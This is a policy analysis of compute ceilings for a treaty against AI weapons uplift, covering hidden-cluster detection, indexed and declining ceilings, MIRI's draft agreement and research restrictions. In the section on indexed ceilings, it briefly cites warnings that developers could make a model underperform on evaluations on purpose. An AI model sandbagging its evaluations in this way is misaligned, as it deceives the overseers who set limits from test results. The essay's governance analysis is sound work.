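A 10^25 FLOP training run would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a month. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility can be before inspectors can no longer find it. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, often rows of cooling towers. These would look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one study, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample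 but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single public study cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do the same run in about ten months. Its cooling units look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and draws 100 kilowatts, similar to millions of other commercial electricity customers.

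These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

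For a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP, satellites would therefore not be enough even in the first year. The treaty would depend on tracking chips from the factory to a monitored site, a method that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to keep working as the requirement falls. Very few companies can make the advanced memory and the lithography machines that AI chips depend on, and tracking works as well for one chip as for ten thousand. The main weakness is the stock of chips sold before the treaty. Because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, a hidden stock would shrink if its owners could not buy or make replacements. But a lower requirement would eventually let people use simpler chips, which secret factories could make more easily.

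Below about 1,000 chips, enforcement requires police work. Scher and colleagues propose compulsory registration, searches of sales records, payments to owners who hand in their chips, undercover operations against smugglers, and protection for whistleblowers. They expect to have registered clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth day, 100 by the hundredth day and 16 in the second year, but they list "Never" for a single H100. MIRI concedes that authorities probably cannot reliably monitor even clusters of 16. Training one model across several sites makes monitoring harder still, because each site can stay below the size inspectors look for.

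That timetable may be too slow for a weapons ceiling. If training a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP when the treaty takes effect, and the requirement falls tenfold a year, it will be 10^23 after two years. A cluster of 16 H100s can do twice that amount in a year, so these clusters would be able to train a dangerous model before the authorities finished registering them. If the requirement fell threefold a year instead, the authorities would finish about a year and a half before the clusters reached that point.

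A ceiling low enough to cover more than small clusters would next reach private machines, such as gaming computers and office workstations. Governments would have to enforce it by registering every capable graphics card or building a limit into it. New cards could come with such a limit, but the owners of existing ones could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues expect the same problem with software updates for data-centre chips. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that limits low enough to stop attacks with very small models would seriously disrupt ordinary academic and business computing.

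Enforcement might still work if a dangerous training run needed many consumer cards. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to pool them. But someone who needs only one card has no accomplices who might talk. On the assumptions used here, the compute requirement would reach a single consumer graphics chip, Barnett's end point for compute governance, in 7.5 years if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, and in 3.6 years if it falls by a factor of 10 each year.

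### Whether the requirement has to fall that far

The compute requirement cannot keep falling by the same factor forever. At a factor of 10 a year, 10^25 FLOP would shrink to a single operation in 25 years. The ceiling would remain workable if the requirement leveled off above the floor, but the evidence on where it might level off is indirect.

Stored knowledge is unlikely to set a high enough limit, since a model can store the facts of a narrow subject with very little compute. Scale-dependence may not set one either, because a single consumer graphics card could perform 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the lower limit in the earlier example, in about 14 months.

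Memory may be a more serious obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so it can fit a model of about 5 billion parameters. A consumer card fits a smaller one. A developer can move some of the data into the computer's main memory, but this slows the run. If the target level requires a larger model, a single card might be unable to train it even if it could perform enough FLOP. But developers keep making small models more capable, so the size needed may fall too.

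Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless, though further research could change this. That suggests the compute requirement was still above the illustrative floor, at least for the dangers they had in mind.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as "almost impossible" to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI that need far less compute, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of AI systems that can run without human help. He considers losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible.

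The rating for algorithmic progress is plausible for progress that has already happened, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. But people could still prevent some future progress, so the rating does not show that the compute requirement must fall to what ordinary hardware can provide. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* similarly warns against concluding that algorithmic progress is unmanageable, since governments could combine compute caps with legal restrictions.

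The parties also might not know how much time was left. All three inputs to the formula are uncertain, and the parties would be estimating the requirement from models they had allowed people to train. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he recommends acting early. This advice suits a weapons ceiling because lowering the ceiling late cannot undo the training of a dangerous model.

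### Running a model that already exists

All these timetables are for training a model, which takes far more computation than running one. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so producing a million tokens takes about 5 × 10^16 operations, roughly one 70-millionth of the number used in its pre-training. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so they would fit on the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run smaller models on a laptop.

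Once someone publishes the parameters of a model at the target level, a training ceiling no longer helps. Secret models are also a problem, because training normally leaves copies of the parameters on many chips and in files saved during the run. According to Barnett, nobody has found a way to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

A published model below the target level can also shorten the timetable, because developers can train it further instead of starting from nothing. The formula should then use only the extra compute needed to bring the best available model up to the target. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published parameters. Their draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed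 could do that much training in six months. If 10^23 FLOP of further training were enough to reach the target level, the requirement would fall to 10^22 FLOP in 2.1 years if it shrank by a factor of 3 each year, or in one year if it shrank by a factor of 10.

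## How a declining or indexed ceiling would be written

A treaty whose weapons ceiling has to fall by a factor of 3 to 20 a year must include a rule for changing that ceiling. There are four main ways to write one. The drafters can schedule reductions in advance, which gives a declining ceiling, or tie the limit to measured software progress, which gives an indexed ceiling. They can also have the limit drop whenever a test shows that a permitted model has become too capable, or leave each change to a body of experts.

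Delay matters under all of them, because the compute requirement keeps falling while people collect data, argue and vote. If the parties act on information that is *d* years old, the requirement has since fallen by a factor of *a*^*d*, where *a* is the annual reduction factor, so the ceiling has to be below the last known requirement by at least that factor. The table gives this minimum margin.

| Age of the information | Margin at a factor of 3 | Margin at a factor of 10 | Margin at a factor of 20 |
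|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| One year | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Two years | 9 | 100 | 400 |

### A schedule fixed in advance

A declining ceiling is the simplest to write. The text lists dates and limits, for example 10^24 FLOP in the first year and 10^23 in the second. Nobody then has to measure software progress, and inspectors only check that developers comply. Developers know years ahead what they may train, and no government can delay a reduction by disputing the evidence or withholding its vote.

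The drafters do have to guess the annual reduction factor, however. If they assume a factor *b* and the true factor is *a*, then after *t* years the ceiling is wrong by a factor of

(*a* / *b*)^*t*

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train when the treaty starts, and the drafters set the ceiling at 10^24 to leave a tenfold margin. They lower the ceiling by a factor of 3 each year because they expect the training requirement to fall at that rate, but it falls by a factor of 10. The margin runs out after 1.9 years. After three years, the ceiling is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the requirement is 10^22, so a developer can lawfully train the dangerous model with about a quarter of the permitted compute. Keeping the tenfold margin would have required a ceiling of 10^21, about 37 times lower.

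With the rates reversed, the ceiling falls tenfold a year while the requirement falls threefold. After three years the ceiling is 10^21 FLOP and the requirement is 3.7 × 10^23, so the ceiling is about 37 times lower than it needs to be to keep a tenfold margin. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs 10^21 FLOP in a month, so the treaty would forbid many harmless training runs at universities and small companies, on machines that nobody inspects.

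The parties can repair the damage from a ceiling that is too low by raising it, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public, which is a reason to assume a steep fall. However, a ceiling that bans ordinary work loses political support, and people are more likely to ignore it. A schedule could reasonably run for two years at a factor of 10 and then need renewal. The text should say that the ceiling keeps falling at the same rate if the parties can't agree on a new schedule, so that a deadlock doesn't freeze it.

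If the ceiling falls tenfold once a year, it has to be set each January at the level needed by December, which is ten times stricter than necessary at the start of the year. Monthly reductions of about 17% avoid most of this excess strictness. The rule should also specify that a training run that begins before a reduction and ends after it is subject to the limit in force when it ends. Otherwise, a developer could start a very slow run the day before each reduction to keep the higher limit.

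Owners can keep models trained lawfully under last year's ceiling if that ceiling was below the compute then needed to reach the target capability level. If the ceiling was too high, some of those models may be dangerous, and lowering this year's ceiling would not affect them. In either case, the treaty needs a separate limit on further training of old models, and that limit must also fall over time.

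### A formula tied to measured progress

For an indexed ceiling, the parties need a technical body that tests models and knows how much compute each one took. The body picks a reference score on some test and records the least training compute with which anyone has reached it. It then updates this record every few months. The ceiling at time *t* is

C(t) = C(0) × R(t) / R(0)

where C(0) is the ceiling on the first day and R is the recorded compute for the reference score. The reference score has to be below the target level, since no permitted model should reach the target. The formula therefore assumes that the compute needed for the target falls as fast as the compute needed for the reference score. For a ceiling aimed at biological weapons and tied to a general test, that is a substantial assumption.

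The drafters could instead have the body estimate an annual rate and apply it to the previous ceiling, but then an error in one year's rate would carry over into every later ceiling. With the formula above, an error disappears as soon as the body corrects the record.

An indexed ceiling can also drop suddenly. In Scher's pair of Alibaba models, the newer one came out seven and a half months after the older one and reached about the same level with an eleventh of the compute. If those two models had held the record for least compute at a reference score, the index would have cut a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to 9 × 10^22 on the day the newer one came out. Using a median over many scores would make the ceiling steadier, as would capping how far it can move in one quarter, but the cap would add delay when software had improved fastest.

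Heim and Koessler considered a related measure, effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for better algorithms. They think it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, based on an agreed basket of tests, but they advise regulators not to use it yet. Researchers disagree on which test to use and on when in a model's development to apply it, and outsiders rarely have the access they would need. A treaty could give inspectors access, but it couldn't settle the scientific disagreement. It would also give developers a reason to score badly, because a good score would lower the ceiling for everyone. Heim and Koessler warn that companies can make a model underperform on purpose. A government could also keep its most efficient methods out of declared training runs.

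If the body recalculates the ceiling every three months from data that are up to three months old, the ceiling can be six months out of date. If compute requirements fall by a factor of 10 a year, they fall by a factor of about 3 in six months, so the ceiling needs a margin of about a factor of 3.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses measured capability, but to adjust a different limit. One of its options would require AI companies to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. The government would track the best models on a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that companies can't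 train for, and would change the required shares if capability rose too fast or too slowly. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares.

The scheme is domestic, concerns existential risk, and sets no ceiling on a training run. It controls how fast the best models improve, whereas a weapons ceiling has to hold capability at a fixed level. But a treaty could copy its practice of letting auditors see models before release, which allows them to measure capability months earlier than someone who waits for a public launch.

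### A reset when a model becomes too capable

The parties could also leave the ceiling alone until test results justify lowering it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model. They would use broad tests of capability, because nobody can list every danger in advance, and add a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. They do not specify which tests to use.

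A weapons treaty has a narrower purpose, so its drafters could use tests in biology and chemistry to trigger a lower ceiling. A trigger set at the capability level the treaty is meant to prevent would come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist and its developer might have published it. Expert performance on a written virology test would be too low a trigger. Several open-weight models already score far above the experts, so it would be met on the day the treaty took effect.

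A lower warning level would give the parties some time to lower the ceiling. Suppose the warning level takes a tenth of the compute that the target level takes. When a model trained at the ceiling first reaches the warning level, the target level still takes ten times the ceiling. The parties then have 2.1 years to act if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, one year if tenfold, and nine months if twentyfold.

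The calculation relies on someone training an efficient model close to the ceiling and testing it promptly. If every developer stays well below the limit or uses old methods, the trigger will not go off even as the compute requirement falls. The calculation also relies on the ratio of ten, which the drafters would have to estimate without a permitted model at the target level. Testers would have to examine each model before its release, and the treaty would have to let them seize the parameters of any model that exceeded the target.

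### Revision by experts or officials

Most existing texts leave it to people to decide how the ceiling changes. Al Ramiah and colleagues call a regular expert panel a "low-tech method" and point out that convening one doesn't settle how it should choose the new ceiling. A panel can weigh evidence that no formula covers, such as a laboratory trial or a sudden advance in training methods. It can also decide case by case what to do about a model that already exists. But its members need time to agree, and the governments that appoint them have interests in the result.

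Miotti's 2023 treaty is a slow version of a declining ceiling. Its yearly conference would first review the 10^24 FLOP ceiling a year after the treaty took effect, by which time the compute required for weapons uplift might have fallen tenfold. The article on revisions includes no formula for changing the ceiling and doesn't specify the majority needed to change it. Eventually an international agency, which the parties would still have to negotiate, would adjust the limits. The agency could also lift the ceiling if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

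Miotti would require the parties to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the ceiling, as well as their development. Each reduction in the ceiling would therefore outlaw models that their owners had trained legally. A government could enforce the ban against a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but could hardly enforce it against everyone who has downloaded a published model.

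Drafters can also leave a gap in a ceiling by tying it to one number format. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reader could argue that none of those operations count. MIRI's later draft closes this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

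In the European Union, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission does so by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, extendable to six. This process is quick compared with treaties, but the stated aim is for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", so it will tend to rise along with the best models. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run of a given size, but they don't make the resulting model more capable.

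The compliance burden will also push a reporting threshold up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to consider updating the compute threshold at least every couple of months. They distinguish a fixed threshold that officials revise from one that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. They would let officials override the automatic kind too. Both of their examples of automatic rules track the largest training runs, so a weapons ceiling that is meant to fall would need a different rule.

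| Design | Who measures | How often the ceiling can change | Likely delay | Models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Nobody, after signature | On set dates, such as monthly | None for planned cuts, possibly years to correct a wrong rate | Owners keep them, with a limit on further training |
| Indexed ceiling | A technical body with access to compute records | Every few months | Three to six months | As for a fixed schedule |
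| Reset after a test | Testers who see models before release | Whenever a model reaches the warning level | Weeks or months, but no change if nobody tests | Testers impound any model past the target |
| Expert revision | A panel, agency or conference | Monthly to yearly, or in an emergency | From days to more than a year | The body decides |

The designs work better together. A schedule could lower the ceiling by default, a technical body could correct it from measurements, and a test result could trigger an immediate cut. Experts would then decide how fast the ceiling falls, and if they deadlocked, it would keep falling on schedule.

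### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed provisions for revision by experts. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit the training code, the data and a compute estimate in advance, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident.

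The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute that would take, and describes its thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the methods available when the agreement starts. A run of that size cost around a million dollars in 2025. The 10^24 FLOP limit allows for some software progress, because MIRI expected one to two years to pass before an agreement took effect.

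A weapons treaty can't simply use MIRI's limit, because helping a novice grow a virus presumably takes a far less capable system than destroying humanity does. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP reached the target capability in mid-2025, and the compute required has fallen tenfold a year since, that requirement is already below MIRI's limit.

The draft lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP. In a weapons treaty, this could exempt the models that pose the danger. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training helps a little, but the definitions apply it to a single run, so negotiators would need to add that successive runs on one model count together.

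The exemptions need the same scrutiny. The draft lets the Technical Body authorise runs above the ceiling for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology. But a medical model trained heavily on virology could directly provide the capability that a weapons ceiling is meant to prevent.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the draft lets the head of the Technical Body immediately change both the compute limits and the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, which is useful because the two have to fall together. But the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either government could restore the old, higher ceiling by doing nothing. A weapons ceiling would be safer if an emergency reduction stood unless both governments voted to cancel it. Governments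 might find that hard to accept, since it would give real power to an international official.

The draft also restricts training methods, to keep the compute requirement from falling so that the ceiling doesn't have to be lowered. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, which MIRI expects to include methods that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. If inspectors can enforce this, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP five years into the agreement will produce roughly the same model as one on the first day. For smaller runs, which don't need approval, MIRI relies on separate limits on research. The contents of the list would matter a great deal for weapons. Distillation, for instance, is an old method, but it would let a developer copy the abilities of a powerful existing model with a small, lawful run.

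### Hooker's objection to counting operations

All of these designs assume that limiting training compute is worthwhile. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds as governments now use them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She attributes much of the improvement to better data and training techniques, and thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Comparing parameters overstates her case somewhat, because developers often train small models on more text, and a FLOP limit includes the compute used for that extra training. Her point about prediction is harder to answer, because it applies to the starting value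 of any ceiling.

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several risk measures. This makes sense for deciding which models to examine, but it would work badly as a ceiling. If the limit were the 95th percentile of last year's training compute, developers who obeyed it would train new models below it, and the next year's limit might be lower again. If many of them trained right up to the limit, it wouldn't move at all. Neither outcome depends on how dangerous a given amount of compute is.

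*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, which is the purpose of a ceiling. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on the grounds that compute may be the only tenable proxy until governments can evaluate models well, and that a mistake often means just some extra paperwork. That is true of a duty to register a model. But for stricter rules, such as limits on how companies may deploy a model, the paper asks for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can adapt, so its defence gives less support to a ceiling.

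MIRI replies that people can learn what a model is capable of only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. An inspector can check the planned compute before the run starts. This is a strong answer for weapons, because the harm may come from anyone who copies the parameters. It justifies using compute to decide whether a run may start, but not setting the ceiling without evidence on capability, so Hooker's objection is also a reason to test the permitted models often and move the ceiling accordingly.

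Those tests have to allow for a determined user, who may let the model compute for much longer than usual. The extra computation helps only up to a point. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Still, testers who give a model only a few seconds per question would underestimate it, and the parties would set the ceiling too high.

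### A limit that tightened and a limit that loosened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for tightening a limit by agreement. Its Article 2 lets the parties adjust the cuts for chemicals already on its list without a new round of ratification. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

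The parties used this power quickly. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

Drafters of a compute ceiling could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, which prevents a single government from blocking a reduction. But its schedule of scientific and technical assessments, required at least every four years, would be far too slow. If the compute requirement fell by a factor of 10 a year, it would fall 10,000-fold in four years. The protocol's parties tightened the limits to protect the ozone layer faster, since a tonne of a given CFC does much the same damage whenever it is released. By contrast, the parties to a compute ceiling would have to keep tightening it just to maintain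 the same protection. The protocol also left existing refrigerators alone, and their number could only shrink as they wore out, whereas people can copy a published model without limit.

American export controls on computers went in the opposite direction. In the 1990s the United States restricted sales of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters at first had to notify the government of sales to these countries above 2,000 MTOPS, and by January 2000 that level had risen to 6,500. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that from August 2000 exporters needed a licence only above 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that the licence threshold rose again in January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000, almost seven times its level 17 months earlier.

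Officials raised the limits because ordinary machines had reached them. *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, in IT World Canada, reports that the administration expected systems with 32 Intel processors to become widely available in 2002, and argued that buyers could get them from other countries. The administration also had evidence that a country could link many small computers to rival a supercomputer. GAO agreed that this clustering had made the controls ineffective, and called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure, but found that the administration had not adequately justified the 2002 increase.

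The same pressure would build as a compute ceiling approached the capacity of ordinary hardware. Manufacturers and researchers would say that the limit was unenforceable and should be raised, and they might be right about enforcement. But a model would be equally dangerous whether or not anyone could stop people from training it. A treaty could separate danger from enforceability by having its technical body publish both the estimated compute requirement and the smallest training run that inspectors can reliably prevent at each review. If the first figure fell below the second, governments would know that the ceiling no longer protected them, whatever number the treaty contained.

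## Restricting research to slow the fall

A training ceiling meant to prevent weapons uplift has to fall because methods improve, so the parties might try to slow that improvement by restricting research. They would have less need for restrictions if the ceiling already slowed improvement by depriving researchers of the computation they use to test ideas.

### The compute behind past innovations

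*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates how much compute it took to develop past algorithmic innovations. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. The inventors of the Transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do the same computation in 28 hours.

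Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model, though often only on a large cluster. Among the other 27, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, faster than chips got cheaper. Barnett describes the compute used for the resource-heavy innovations as doubling every year.

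Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. One limited the total compute for an innovation to what GPT-2 took to train, on the order of 10^21 FLOP, and another limited the hardware to eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

Both caps are much stricter than a training ceiling, which limits each run but not the total compute of a group's experiments. The innovation on the list that used the most compute took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so a ceiling of 10^24 would not have blocked any of the 36. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could have done the computation for any one of the other 35 within a year. Eight of the papers used faster hardware than that, but all eight concern ways of spreading a large model over many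 chips or fitting it into memory. These methods make big runs practical without much reducing the number of operations. The hardware is unknown for 13 innovations, including most of those that used the most compute.

The study probably understates how much compute research takes, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and whatever companies have kept secret. If the trend in compute use continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

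### Gains that appear only at scale

Other researchers give compute a larger role. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. In their reconstruction, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain up to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. These two ideas saved more compute as training runs grew, even when nobody improved them. A ceiling would stop that growth. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which examined selected algorithms case by case, also found that the advances with the most impact tend to depend on compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly, so finding the good ones requires larger experiments.

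But an idea that helps at large scale can be discovered in a small experiment. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and its inventors found it with 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla correction is a better example for the view that such discoveries require large experiments. The earlier guidance was wrong partly because it came from small models, and the experiments that corrected it took about 10^23 FLOP.

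The ideas that force a training ceiling down are those that save compute in runs below it, and developers can test them lawfully. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* expects researchers to concentrate on such ideas if hardware stops growing. Barnett likewise thinks strong caps could shift research towards methods that are cheap to develop and suit small models. A ceiling would therefore probably slow research as a whole but steer more of it towards these ideas. The size of both effects is a guess, because all the evidence comes from years when compute was plentiful.

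### What MIRI's draft would restrict

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues adds direct limits. It would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, across scattered sites, or for getting around the compute limits
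- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- more efficient chip designs

The first two categories also cover approaches other than machine learning. A Research Controls division would sort restricted work into banned research and controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. It would also answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundaries as the field changed. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

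Research on particular applications stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft lists medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went further. It would restrict any improvement in the capability or efficiency of the methods behind leading models, including how developers select and generate data. It would also restrict training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

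The narrower wording is easier to defend but may miss much of what lowers the compute requirement. Ten improvements that each saved a factor of 1.26 would together save a factor of 10 if their effects multiplied, though none would be dramatic on its own. A weapons treaty that relied on research limits would need the wider wording or a rule about cumulative savings.

### How inspectors would check

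Under the MIRI draft, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and take confidential reports from anyone who accidentally found a restricted result. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, so either of the council's first two members could block an inspection of its own territory.

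Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. His model for rewards is the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he favours software that reads their code and reports only violations, so that foreign inspectors don't see trade secrets. The software would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that it had read the right code.

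He also wants inspectors to check training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A group might discover a new method on a small hidden cluster, but it would reveal itself by using that method on a large monitored one. This protection would weaken as the compute requirement fell, because the group could eventually train the dangerous model on the hidden cluster too.

### The case for restrictions

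Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it because they think limits on compute would otherwise fail, since inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers as the compute requirement fell. They see restricting a small profession as the way to avoid that monitoring.

The team also worries that compute requirements could drop suddenly. By one estimate, the Transformer cut them by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar advance might come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. People learn from much less data than current models do, which the team takes as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist.

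They think enforcement looks feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The head of one laboratory estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. Wider definitions give much larger numbers, such as the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions with some technical knowledge of AI. Scher's working figure is tens of thousands.

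Most of these people want legal and respectable jobs, and investors would avoid a banned field. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would drop to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. To see what that could be worth, suppose that progress on a logarithmic scale is proportional to effort. If the share of effort that remains is *e*, the annual reduction factor changes from *a* to

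*a*^*e*

With *a* at 10 and *e* at 0.1, the new annual factor is 1.26, and a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would take 30 years to fall to 10^22 instead of three. This assumes that progress falls in proportion to research effort, which is optimistic. The remaining researchers might pursue only the most promising ideas, and they would have everything already published to build on. If a tenth of the effort still produced half the progress, the factor would be 3.2 and the fall would take six years.

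### Objections and replies

The draft is meant only to keep new methods from appearing, since nobody can withdraw those that are already public. The compute requirement could still fall for a while as less skilled developers caught up with known practice and companies' secrets leaked. Scher suggests securing those secrets early but concedes that they are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect.

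A ban aimed at algorithms would also miss the compute savings that come from better data. In Dwarkesh Patel's experiment on very small runs, newer data saved more compute than newer training recipes. Scher admits that improvements in data are hard to define and detect. He suggests limits on the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers, but the techniques for proving which data a developer used are not ready.

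Another objection is that general research serves medicine and industry. The draft exempts applications, but this only partly addresses the objection. Better ways to train all models also make a hospital's diagnostic model cheaper, and the draft could ban research into them. Officials would also have to judge research by its later effects, which Scher calls inherently difficult to predict. He warns that governments could abuse the controls to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

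The precedents are mixed. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is produced, even if a private citizen produces it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Until 1996 the United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography. Cryptography is the closer parallel to AI because it is a general technology with many ordinary uses.

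States may also hide programmes. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, which is about what half of Barnett's innovations needed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but no country has ever done so. The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that large projects involve many people and one of them may talk.

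Secret state programmes matter less for a weapons ceiling than for MIRI's purpose. A government that wants biological weapons can hire biologists, and its training method or model would help a small group elsewhere only if it leaked.

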